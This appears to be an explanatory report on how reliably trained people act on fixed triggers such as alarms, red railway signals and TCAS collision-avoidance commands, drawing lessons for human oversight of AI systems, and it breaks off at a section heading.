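# How reliably trained people respond to fixed triggers, and what this means for human oversight of AI

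## What a trained response to a fixed trigger is and how its reliability is measured

A trained response to a fixed trigger is an action that a person has practised and should carry out whenever a particular signal appears. For example, a horn sounds in the control room of a chemical plant when the pressure in a reactor passes a set limit, and the operator has 60 seconds to open a relief valve. The plant's engineers chose the trigger (the horn), the response (opening the valve) and the deadline (60 seconds) before the shift began, so in principle the operator has nothing to work out when the horn sounds.

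Railways, airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants depend on trained responses to fixed triggers, and companies that build and use AI increasingly do too. The basic measure of reliability is the response rate, which is the share of real triggers that people respond to correctly within the time allowed. Every other real trigger counts as a miss, whether the operator did nothing or opened the right valve too late. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a horn sounds or someone opens a valve when the pressure is normal.

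### Why human oversight of AI relies on such responses

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that one should. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone more senior. Overseers may have software that warns them when an important measure goes out of bounds. When a warning at a set threshold requires the overseer to halt the process, the trigger and response have the same form as the horn and the valve.

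Some oversight has no fixed trigger. A radiologist who rereads a scan after an AI tool has marked it is looking for errors that nobody could list beforehand, and no signal sounds when there is one. Gaube and colleagues call this error detection and distinguish it from handover, in which a person takes control because the AI has failed or reached the limit of what it can do. Handover is much closer to responding to a fixed trigger, if a signal marks the failure.

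Lawmakers and designers have several reasons to count on prepared responses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind, and Gaube and colleagues observe that many fields now regard the human overseer as perhaps the final safeguard. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, notes that oversight during operation is the stage at which a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That window may be short, and a practised response requires little deliberation. Prepared responses are also easy to administer, because a company can write "if A happens, do B" into a safety plan, teach it to staff and check afterwards whether they did it.

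Much of the EDPS document lists assumptions that make such plans look safer than they are. One is that an automated system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. But a system may register high uncertainty and have no mechanism for turning it into an alert. The operator's training then makes no difference, because the operator never receives a trigger. A response rate that counts only actual alerts leaves these cases out, so it can be high even when the system is badly protected.

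### Four steps from signal to result

Between the horn and the open valve, four things have to go right. The operator must notice the signal, recognise what it means, decide to act, and then act correctly in time. Write p1 to p4 for the chances of success at the four steps, each one given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the whole response succeeds is their product:

P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4

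If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, P is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so the operator misses almost one real trigger in five. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

A chain like this is also no more reliable than its least reliable step. Suppose operators notice, recognise and act correctly 99% of the time at each step, but decide to act only 60% of the time. The overall rate is 58%, and perfect training in the other three steps would raise it only to 60%.

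The condition "given that the earlier steps succeeded" is easy to forget. Imagine that 5% of operators are exhausted and would fail at any step, while the rest never fail. The group scores 95% when tested separately on each of the four steps, and its overall response rate is also 95%, not the 81% obtained by multiplying the four scores. Anyone who multiplies figures from separate tests therefore needs to check whether the same people failed each time, or whether the failures fell on the same nights. Nuclear engineers have formal methods for estimating human error probability; the 81% here only illustrates how quickly small losses add up.

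Training probably has the least effect on the decision to act. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer must understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A drill can easily miss these problems, because shutting down a simulated reactor loses no money and the operator doesn't have to justify it to a manager.

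### How practice builds a response

Psychologists distinguish controlled processing, which is slow and takes effort, from automatic processing, which is fast and needs little attention. The classic evidence on how controlled processing becomes automatic comes from *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977). Four people looked for target letters in a rapid series of 20 displays, each lasting a fifth of a second. The targets always came from one set of nine consonants and the letters to be ignored from another. Over 1,500 trials, the participants went from detecting just over 50% of the targets to detecting about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to about 3%. They reported laboriously rehearsing the target letters for roughly the first 600 trials and then gradually stopping.

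After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two sets and told the participants. Detection fell well below that of complete beginners. Participants had first needed about 900 trials to reach 90%, but they needed about 2,100 to get back there after the swap. An organisation that changes the meaning of a familiar alert can expect a similar kind of effect, in which its most practised staff may do worse than newcomers for a while.

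Consistency matters as much as repetition. In Schneider and Fisk's *Degree of consistent training* (1982), nine students searched for letters that were all targets equally often but differed in how often the students had to ignore them. A letter that was always a target was still becoming easier to detect after 840 appearances. Practice helped less the more often students had to ignore a letter, and it didn't help at all when they had to ignore the letter twice for every time they had to find it.

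The trial counts don't transfer directly to a control room, since a horn is far easier to notice than a letter flashed for 80 milliseconds. Still, a worker who drills once a month gets only 12 repetitions a year, and many of the alarms the worker hears between drills call for no action. More frequent practice and more consistent alarms could bring a large benefit. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, in *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, conclude that a loss of mental capacity mainly harms controlled processing, which is a good argument for making emergency responses automatic in advance. They also conclude that automatic processes are hard to control, so a well-drilled worker may give the trained response when the situation calls for a different one.

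Implementation intentions are a much easier technique that needs no long practice. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer gave this name to plans of the form "if situation X occurs, then I will do Y", as distinct from goals such as "I want to achieve Z". Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, write that laboratory experiments suggest that the plan makes X easier to notice and links X so closely to Y that the action starts with little further thought. Of the four steps, the plan helps with noticing and moves the decision to an earlier, calmer moment.

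How much if-then plans help has become less certain with time. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* reports that a larger analysis, published by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer in 2024, found an average of 0.36 across 642 tests, and 0.27 for changes in behaviour alone. One statistical correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the overall average to 0.15, though another left it almost unchanged at 0.35. The subset of 373 comparisons with a clear if-then plan had a higher average of 0.43, but Melum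 and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, caution that this subset leans heavily towards laboratory studies.

These figures are effect sizes, not success rates. As a rough conversion, which assumes a bell curve behind each yes-or-no outcome, an effect of 0.36 would raise a response rate of 90% to about 95%, and an effect of 0.15 would raise it to about 92%. Field results vary widely. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial at an English medical practice in which 92% of women who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended it, against 69% of the others. In a trial with 287,228 registered US voters, turnout was 43.8% among those phoned to prompt a voting plan and 42.9% among those not phoned. The women in the screening trial were already highly motivated, whereas many of the voters never picked up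 the phone. Professional operators are presumably more like the women, but unlike either group, they start with an if-then plan in their written procedure, so their results may already include part of the gain from planning.

### Remembering to act later

The horn requires an immediate response, but many oversight duties have to be done later. An engineer may have to check a log again in two hours, or restore a safeguard once a test is over. Such duties depend on prospective memory, the ability to remember an intended action at the right moment. Dismukes, in *Prospective Memory in Workplace and Everyday Situations*, warns that forgetting can be fatal. According to *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, an air traffic controller at Los Angeles forgot to clear one plane for take-off before clearing another to land, and the collision killed 34 people.

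Forgetting to act seems to be by far the most common memory failure that pilots report. Of 75 incident reports in which airline pilots described a clear memory lapse, 74 concerned an action they had meant to perform and one a forgotten fact, though pilots may be more likely to notice and report a forgotten action. Interruptions are particularly dangerous. The Association for Psychological Science's *When We Forget to Remember* describes several airline disasters that happened after something interrupted the crew's preflight routine. The crews had never formed a separate intention to do the missed step, because they normally did it as part of the routine.

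A busy overseer is at a further disadvantage. *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty* found that a harder main task slowed people's processing of what they had to remember, although it did not make them forget more often. If-then plans also help somewhat here, and *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory* cites an average effect of 0.45 in younger adults. In most laboratory tasks, however, people hold an intention for seconds or minutes and get many attempts, whereas at work they may have to hold it for hours and get one chance.

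### Why a good alarm for a rare event is usually wrong

In the cases so far, the trigger signalled a real danger. Whether it usually does depends on the base rate, which is the share of checks in which the danger is present. Suppose a company runs an AI agent 100,000 times and 100 of the runs are dangerous. Its alarm goes off in 99% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones, which would make it a very good alarm by most standards.

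The alarm then sounds for 99 of the 100 dangerous runs. It also sounds for 1% of the 99,900 harmless runs, which makes 999 false alarms. The staff hear 1,098 alarms in all, of which 99, or 9%, are real. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm and f the share of harmless cases that do so, then

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

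If the base rate were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, half of the alarms would be real. The company cannot choose its base rate, so to make half of the alarms real at one in 1,000, it would have to cut the false alarm rate on harmless runs from 1% to about 0.1%. Engineers can usually do that by setting a stricter threshold, but then more dangerous runs pass without an alarm.

The person on duty therefore gets about ten false alarms for every real one. Someone who dismisses each alarm as probably false is right ten times out of eleven but misses the real event. In Schneider and Fisk's experiment, practice stopped improving people's responses to a letter when they had to ignore it only twice for each time they had to respond. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that frequent false alarms, besides annoying people, may undo the consistency on which automatic responses depend.

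### Habituation and the decline of vigilance

Two further processes weaken a response, and people often confuse them. The first is habituation, in which someone responds less to a signal because they meet it often and it seldom matters. People who live beside a railway, for example, stop noticing the trains. Habituation doesn't require any judgment about the signal. In the second process, an operator learns that most alarms are false and reasonably gives them less weight. A new sound may restore attention for a while after habituation, but an operator who has learned to discount an alarm has good reason to change only if the alarm becomes more accurate.

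Long watches can reduce vigilance even when there have been no false alarms. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. In such a decline, watchers can lose sensitivity, so that they no longer perceive the signal. They can also become more reluctant to report it, because after an hour of seeing nothing they expect nothing and want stronger evidence before speaking up. People who oversee a reliable automated system have long, quiet watches, and they may also develop automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output or silence without enough checking.

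In the four-step chain, habituation and fatigue mostly make people worse at noticing the trigger, while a history of false alarms mostly makes them less likely to decide to act on it. A drill at ten in the morning, when everyone is fresh and expecting it, doesn't test either step very well.

### How researchers measure response rates

Field records are useful because the triggers and the stakes are real. Flight recorders, for example, let analysts see how often pilots obey collision-avoidance commands. But calculating a response rate requires knowing the total number of triggers as well as the number missed. If a plant reports 30 missed alarms in a year, it missed 10% of real alarms if there were 300, but only 0.01% if there were 300,000. Many organisations also log only the misses that led to damage, which can make the recorded response rate too high.

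In a simulator, the researcher sets the number of emergencies, can repeat a rare one as often as the budget allows, and can time responses to the second. But trainees expect an emergency because nearly every session contains one, whereas at work they may go years without one. Accurate measurements could therefore show a crew responding correctly to 98% of emergencies in the simulator and 80% at work.

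Surveys are cheap and can collect information that no recorder captures, such as why somebody held back, but they are a weak measure of what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively, and from 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported it themselves.

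The last of the four kinds of evidence is the unannounced test, in which a supervisor sets off the trigger during ordinary work and observes the response. For most purposes it is the best of the four, because people respond with their usual level of attention and their usual reluctance to disrupt the work. Such evidence is scarce because managers can use only triggers that are safe to stage, each test interrupts real operations, and after a few tests staff may begin to suspect that any alarm is a test.

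### What a record without failures allows one to conclude

Small numbers of trials are a particular problem when nobody has failed yet. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is approximately 3/n, which is used as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

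An emergency team that has passed 300 drills in a row may therefore still fail as often as once in 100 attempts. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 drills without a failure, which would take 250 years at one drill a month.

Even this limit is generous, because the rule assumes independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business* notes. Three hundred drills by the same ten people amount to fewer than 300 independent trials, since whatever one person misunderstands will affect all of that person's attempts. The limit also applies only to the kind of trial that took place, so a record of no failures in announced drills puts no limit on the failure rate at four in the morning after a run of false alarms.

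## Train drivers stopping at red signals

A red railway signal is one of the clearest triggers in any workplace. It has one meaning, every driver knows it, and British drivers together stop at red millions of times a year. When a train passes a stop signal without permission, the industry calls it a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. The term covers both a train that stops a few metres too late and one that runs into the path of another. Most SPADs have little or no potential to cause harm, according to *Signals passed at danger*, a page by Britain's rail regulator, ORR, and many are small misjudgements of distance or braking.

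*Human Factors in Accident and Incident Investigation and Reporting* (Hyatt and McCulloch, 2025) counts 965 signals passed at danger (SPADs) in Britain between April 2021 and early February 2025, or about 250 a year. RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, estimates that around two thirds of SPADs could lead to a collision involving a passenger train. Only a few trains go far enough past the signal to risk a collision, and about one in 80 of those would collide.

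### How a driver prepares to stop

A train travelling at 125 mph needs about two miles to stop, so its driver usually has to start braking long before the red signal comes into view. Stanton and Walker, in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*, describe the signals that give the driver advance warning. Green means that at least the next three sections of track are clear. A double yellow means that two are clear, and a single yellow means that only one is, so the driver must be ready to stop at the next signal. A driver who has obeyed the yellows has already done most of the braking by the time the red appears.

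Drivers have to use more judgment at yellow signals than at red ones. At a double yellow, the driver of a slow train with good brakes may not need to do anything, while the driver of a fast train may need to brake at once.

Drivers also get a warning in the cab. About 200 yards before a signal, equipment on the track triggers the Automatic Warning System (AWS). If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds. If it is double yellow, single yellow or red, the driver hears the same horn and must press a button within a few seconds or the brakes come on automatically. Pressing the button turns a display on the desk, called the sunflower, from black to black and yellow, to remind the driver that the last sound was a warning.

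### One failure in 43,000

Hyatt and McCulloch, drawing on work by the RSSB and University of Huddersfield group, report that British train drivers pass a red signal about once in every 43,000 approaches to one. That is a response rate of about 99.998%. A driver who met ten reds a shift and worked 200 shifts a year would pass one without stopping about once every 21 years.

Failures are fairly easy to count, because a train that passes a red signal without permission sets off an alarm in the signalling centre. Counting the red signals that drivers approached is much harder, and the industry used to rely on small surveys of drivers. Zhao, Stow and Harrison, in *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, used signalling records instead. These show when a train enters and leaves each section of track and when the signal at the end of the section changes, but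 not the train's speed or exact position. The difficulty is that a signal often clears while the train is still approaching, so the driver never has to stop.

The researchers therefore calculated how long a stop would take. Let v be the train's speed on entering the section, d the section's length in metres and a the braking rate. They estimated v from other trains' records, set a at 3% of gravity, or about 0.29 metres per second squared, and assumed that drivers stop 12 metres before the signal. Braking alone takes v/a seconds. A train that keeps a steady speed and then brakes to a stop takes

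T = (d − 12)/v + v/(2a)

On one section near Liverpool, trains enter at about 50 mph (22.4 metres per second), and the distance to the signal, d, is 1,600 metres. A train stopping at the signal takes about 109 seconds to reach it, including about 76 seconds of braking. If the signal clears 60 seconds after the train enters, the train almost certainly kept moving. If it clears after 150 seconds, the train had probably been standing for about 40. When the signal clears between 76 and 109 seconds, the method labels the approach a possible stop and groups it with the red approaches.

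Zhao and his colleagues applied the method to 74 million approaches to 9,386 signals in 2014 and 2015. The train stopped at a red signal in about 5% of them. In another 5%, the signal was red when the train entered the section but cleared in time.

The method did well in two small checks. It correctly classified all 118 signals that observers passed while riding in drivers' cabs, and all 35 stops at red in a sample of on-train recordings. By the 3/n rule for records without failures, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5% for the signals seen from the cab and 9% for the recorded stops. Data needed for the method were missing for 38% of the approaches in which the signal was red on entry. For these the researchers used a simpler rule, which agreed with the main method 84% of the time.

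An earlier estimate by Stow, Zhao and Harrison, from seven signalling areas, put the share of approaches at red at 3.3%. If the true share were 3.3% rather than 5%, the failure rate would be one in 28,000 instead of one in 43,000, which is still very low. A rough calculation supports the published figure. Five per cent of the 74 million signal approaches is 3.7 million red approaches, recorded over 244 days in 83 of Britain's 160 signalling areas. If the other areas are similar, the national total is about 10.7 million a year, and 250 to 300 signals passed at danger (SPADs) a year would mean a failure rate of one in 36,000 to 43,000.

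Harrison, Stow and colleagues (2022) conclude in *At the limit?* that drivers are approaching the currently accepted limits of human performance. Those limits are estimates of how reliably people do simple tasks, so they don't prove that nobody could do better, but they suggest that more training of the same kind would help little.

### Why some signals catch more drivers

Most signals in the Huddersfield data were red on fewer than 5% of approaches, but a few were red almost every time. These probably included some at platform ends and depot exits. An investigator who knows only the number of SPADs (signals passed at danger) at a signal can therefore easily mistake a signal that is often red for a badly designed one, or the reverse.

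Some signals are harder to obey than others. Gibson, Mills and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Human Factors in Supporting Safety Learning from Railway Incidents*, note that placing two signals side by side makes them easier for drivers to confuse. In a 2018 case in Queensland, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a driver had probably misread the green signal on the adjacent line as his own. After a train passed a red signal at Purley in 1989, prosecutors blamed the driver, but a court acquitted him years later on new evidence that trains had already passed the same signal at red four times.

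A red signal is also easier to miss where reds are rare, because the driver expects green. RAIU's *Investigation into SPADs on the IÉ network* (2016), by Ireland's rail accident investigators, describes a driver who expected green at a signal because he had never approached it at red. ATSB (2024) investigated a freight train that had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The driver then passed a yellow and a red without slowing or preparing to stop. Single cases like these show that expecting green can lead a trained driver to miss a red, but they can't show how much it raises the failure rate.

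SPAD rates also vary by type of train. Freight trains meet 2.3 times as many reds per mile as passenger trains, and empty passenger trains over 4.5 times as many. This only partly explains their worse records, because both also have more SPADs per red approach. RSSB points to freight trains' slower brakes and to fatigue, since many freight trains run overnight and empty trains tend to run at the start and end of the day.

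Drivers seldom see a red and decide to ignore it. Investigators had recorded causes for 456 of the 965 SPADs that Hyatt and McCulloch counted, and 71% of these involved a slip or lapse, the kind of error people make in routine tasks without realising it. In one case, the driver was watching a train on the next line and trying to work out whether it would make him late for a social event. Errors of conscious judgment played a part in 22%. So in the four-step chain from signal to result, drivers mostly fail at noticing the signal or recognising what it means, rather than at deciding to stop.

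### How drivers came to cancel the warning by habit

AWS was supposed to catch these lapses. But once the driver has pressed the button to acknowledge a warning, the system leaves the braking to the driver. According to Rail Engineer, nobody foresaw that a driver might acknowledge the warnings before a red signal and then drive on.

McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 of them (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of them said it had happened only a few times, and about 2% said it happened daily. In a small sample of train recordings, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded on seven of eleven occasions, apparently after seeing the equipment on the track ahead. When drivers waited for the horn, they took an average of 0.6 seconds to press the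 button.

On five of the eleven occasions the driver then accelerated, or was already doing so. This was mostly legitimate, since the horn also sounds for some speed restrictions and level crossings and often requires no braking. Drivers still pressed the button quickly and reliably, so they had not habituated to the horn. They had to press the button every time it sounded but had to brake only sometimes, so only the button press got the consistent practice that builds an automatic response. Railway records from 1996 to 2002 fit this account. The most common cause of a SPAD was a failure to respond to a caution signal, and in such cases the driver typically cancelled the warning correctly and then didn't brake.

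The best-known example of a driver passing a red signal is the collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London on 5 October 1999. A commuter train left Paddington station at 8:06 and passed two green signals. At a double yellow, the driver cancelled the warning horn and braked gently from 44 to 39 mph. He cancelled the horn again at a single yellow but let the train coast on. At signal SN109, which was red, he cancelled a third warning and passed the signal about two seconds later, with the power rising to maximum. He applied the emergency brake 36 seconds after that, but the train hit an express coming the other way at a combined speed of about 130 mph. Both drivers and 29 other people died, and more than 400 were injured.

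Habitual cancelling is only one possible explanation of the driver's actions. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, blamed the poor visibility of SN109 and low sunlight, but said that he couldn't fully explain what the driver did. Stanton and Walker consider five explanations and favour a combination of errors, in which the driver forgot the single yellow and took the last horn to refer to a nearby speed restriction sign. The driver had been qualified for just over a month and had never had to stop at that gantry. On 19 of his 20 previous trips out of Paddington, the signals he met there had been green, and on the other, SN109 had changed from red to green as he approached.

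### Automatic braking after Ladbroke Grove

Britain then fitted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) across the network. It applies the brakes if a train passes a protected signal at red or approaches one too fast, and the driver can't prevent this by pressing a button in advance. The regulator credits TPWS with a large reduction in serious SPADs. The industry also introduced new driving policies and withdrew old carriages at around the same time, which probably explains some of the improvement.

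TPWS mainly limits the consequences of a driver's error. Near Didcot in 2007, a driver did not respond correctly to a caution signal and then passed a red. RAIB (2008), Britain's rail accident investigators, reported that TPWS worked correctly, but the train still stopped on the junction, where another train could have hit it. Drivers can also misunderstand an automatic stop. McLeod and colleagues describe a scenario in which a driver mistakes the TPWS braking for an AWS fault, resets the system and drives off again.

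The number of SPADs has levelled off at 250 to 300 a year. RSSB's *2025*, an article on its signal data, gives a total of 294 for 2024. The regulator, ORR, says in its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2023 to 2024* that the industry is "at the limit of human reliability" and that it expects no significant change without a settled approach to future train protection.

### Pointing and calling

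Japanese train drivers point at each signal and say its state aloud, a practice called pointing and calling that is meant to keep their attention on the signal. In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested the practice in a laboratory with a simple button-pressing task. People made about 2.4 errors per 100 actions when they neither pointed nor called, and about 0.4 when they did both, a reduction of roughly 84%.

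Saying the signal's colour aloud might work better than pressing the AWS button, because the driver has to look at the signal to know which word to say, whereas the button press is the same for every horn. But a driver who has seen 33 greens in a row might well say "green" before looking.

The size of the laboratory effect probably doesn't carry over to train driving. Even with pointing and calling, the participants made an error about once in 260 actions, which is more than 160 times the rate at which British drivers pass red signals. They were doing a different task, with much more room for improvement. To measure the benefit in service, researchers would need to count SPADs and red approaches for drivers who point and call, and for comparable drivers who don't. The laboratory result is a good reason to run this comparison, but a railway can't use it to work out how many SPADs the practice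 prevents.

### What a rare emergency lacks

Drivers stop reliably at red signals in large part because yellow signals warn them first. Suppose a driver has three chances to realise that a stop is coming, at the double yellow, the single yellow and the red, and misses each 3% of the time. If the misses are independent, the driver misses all three about once in 37,000 approaches, which is close to the British rate. Real drivers have less protection than this, because a driver who first notices the red at full speed can't stop in time. Their misses also aren't independent, since a driver who wrongly believes that the line is clear may misread every signal that follows.

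Most control-room emergencies have no equivalent of the yellow signals that warn a train driver of a red ahead. The alarm may be the first sign of trouble, and the operator may not have heard it for five years, whereas a driver practises stopping on every shift. Managers can make the alarm clear by using its sound for only one event, which the railways never did with the AWS horn. Engineers can sometimes add an automatic shutdown in case nobody responds. Frequent practice is harder to provide, because drills can imitate the actions but not the ordinary working conditions in which a driver meets a red signal.

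## Pilots obeying collision-avoidance commands

Pilots get collision-avoidance commands far less often than train drivers meet red signals. The commands come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, and pilots have five seconds to start obeying them. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, counted one command for every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

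### How TCAS issues a command

About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. If that moment is near and the predicted gap is too small, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns amber on the display. The pilots look for it and prepare to manoeuvre, but don't do so yet.

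If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. The voice gives a vertical order, such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off", and never tells the crew to turn. The instruments show which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that they don't send both crews the same way.

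IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, set out how pilots should respond in their guidance *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). In most aircraft the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. The pilot should begin within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If TCAS later changes the advisory, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond, and a reversal from climb to descent calls for 0.35 g. A few other warnings, such as those for a stall or nearby ground, take precedence over TCAS advisories.

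The designers assumed that a pilot takes 5 seconds to react to an advisory and then accelerates at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. A climb advisory normally requires 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot in level flight needs 1,500/483, or 3.1 seconds, to reach that rate after reacting. The total is 8.1 seconds from the advisory.

### Why the command overrides the controller

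On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew kept obeying the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

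The rules of the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, then made explicit that pilots are to follow the advisory even when the controller says the opposite. The advisory takes priority because the two TCAS units coordinate their orders, whereas a controller may not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. IATA and EUROCONTROL state that controllers, in turn, should not try to change the path of an aircraft that is responding to an advisory.

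Engineers also changed the software. EUROCONTROL's safety study *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017; RA stands for resolution advisory) describes a weakness in the older version 7.0. If both aircraft climbed or both descended while staying within 100 feet of each other's altitude, TCAS didn't reverse its orders. Version 7.1 can detect that one crew is going the wrong way and reverse the other crew's order.

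Some crews have still followed a controller instead of TCAS, despite a clear rule against it. Over Switzerland in 2011, the crew of a small business jet began to climb as TCAS ordered. Nine seconds later the controller told them to descend, and they did. The jet passed an Airbus with 50 feet between them vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (about 1.1 km) horizontally. Both pilots were experienced managers at their company, and *TCAS RA Survey*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that investigators could find no explanation for their actions.

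### A year of radar recordings

Aircraft automatically transmit each resolution advisory to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can count the advisories pilots followed as well as those they didn't. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of these recordings from central and western Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The analysis included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, since a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond. The recordings lacked the details needed to judge 144 of these, which left 1,032.

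The first analysis, Method A, compared each aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed that TCAS required. By then, pilots had followed 38% of the advisories, responded too weakly to 24% and flown in the opposite direction on 34%. On the remaining 4%, they had exceeded the required speed. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were following 55% at the 12-second mark.

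| Advisory | Number | Followed at 8 seconds | Too weak at 8 seconds | Opposite at 8 seconds | Followed at 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 57% | 18% | 21% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% | 31% |
| Stop descending and level off | 353 | 42% | 12% | 41% | 68% |
| Stop climbing and level off | 406 | 44% | 10% | 42% | 58% |

Nearly all of the improvement between 8 and 12 seconds came from the level-off advisories. Pilots told to climb did no better with the extra time.

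A second advisory can be even more urgent than the first. In 29 cases, TCAS followed its first advisory with a stronger or reversed one, or with a new order to climb or descend, because the first manoeuvre wasn't creating enough space. Pilots correctly followed nine of these 29 second advisories within 8 seconds.

The response rate excludes flights whose crews could not have received a command. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, and 1.4% had it switched off or not working.

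### How much of the failure is real

Method A's figure of a third almost certainly exaggerates how many pilots flew the wrong way. Level-off advisories typically arise when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet from another aircraft's. The average vertical speed when they were issued was above 2,100 feet per minute. TCAS does not factor in the pilot's plan to level off at that altitude, so it predicts a collision.

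Suppose a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute responds exactly as the designers assumed. After 5 seconds of reaction and 3 seconds at 0.25 g, the aircraft is still climbing at

2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 feet per minute

Method A can count this as an opposite response even though the pilot has done everything right. But the same pilot would be level just over 9 seconds after the advisory, so the standard manoeuvre doesn't explain why 22% of pilots told to stop climbing were still counted as opposite at 12 seconds. The researchers looked at individual cases and found that most of these crews had levelled off late. One crew levelled off more than 20 seconds after the advisory and still passed the other aircraft with 952 feet to spare.

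Radar timing also introduces errors, partly in the pilots' favour. The recordings can register an advisory up to 3 seconds late, so the 8-second check may have taken place as much as 11 seconds after the advisory. But the tracking software smooths the aircraft's altitude and may be slow to show a change.

Method B takes the aircraft's starting speed into account. For a climb advisory, the pilot counts as following at 8 seconds if the aircraft's vertical speed exceeds the smaller of two values:

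v₀ + 3 × 483 − 300, or 1,200 feet per minute

Here v₀ is the vertical speed when the advisory came, and the 300 allows for errors in the data. A pilot who was descending at 1,000 feet per minute meets the standard by climbing at 150 feet per minute. By this standard, pilots followed 55% of all advisories at 8 seconds and 54% at 12 seconds. At 8 seconds, they had responded too weakly to 31%, shown no response to 9%, and changed speed in the wrong direction on 1%.

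Under Method B, wrong-way responses almost disappeared, but pilots still followed only 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories at 8 seconds, compared with more than 60% of level-off advisories. Of 35 crews that had not responded to a climb advisory at 8 seconds, none was following it at 12 seconds, so they were not just slow. Twenty were still not responding, two had begun to move the wrong way, and for the other 13 the advisory had ended.

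Pilots in level flight complied least often, following two of 38 commands to climb or descend. A pilot who is already climbing may satisfy a climb command with little or no action, whereas a pilot in level flight has to make a deliberate change. This suggests that some of the recorded successes needed hardly any response, though 38 cases are too few to estimate how many.

As one would expect, crews who showed no response to a climb advisory passed closer to the other aircraft, on average, than crews who followed it. In encounters where the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally, the average vertical distance was 297 feet for crews who showed no response and 625 feet for those who followed the advisory. The first average rests on 17 cases, including one with a vertical gap of only 24 feet, and the second on just two.

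### What pilots say about the advisories they didn't follow

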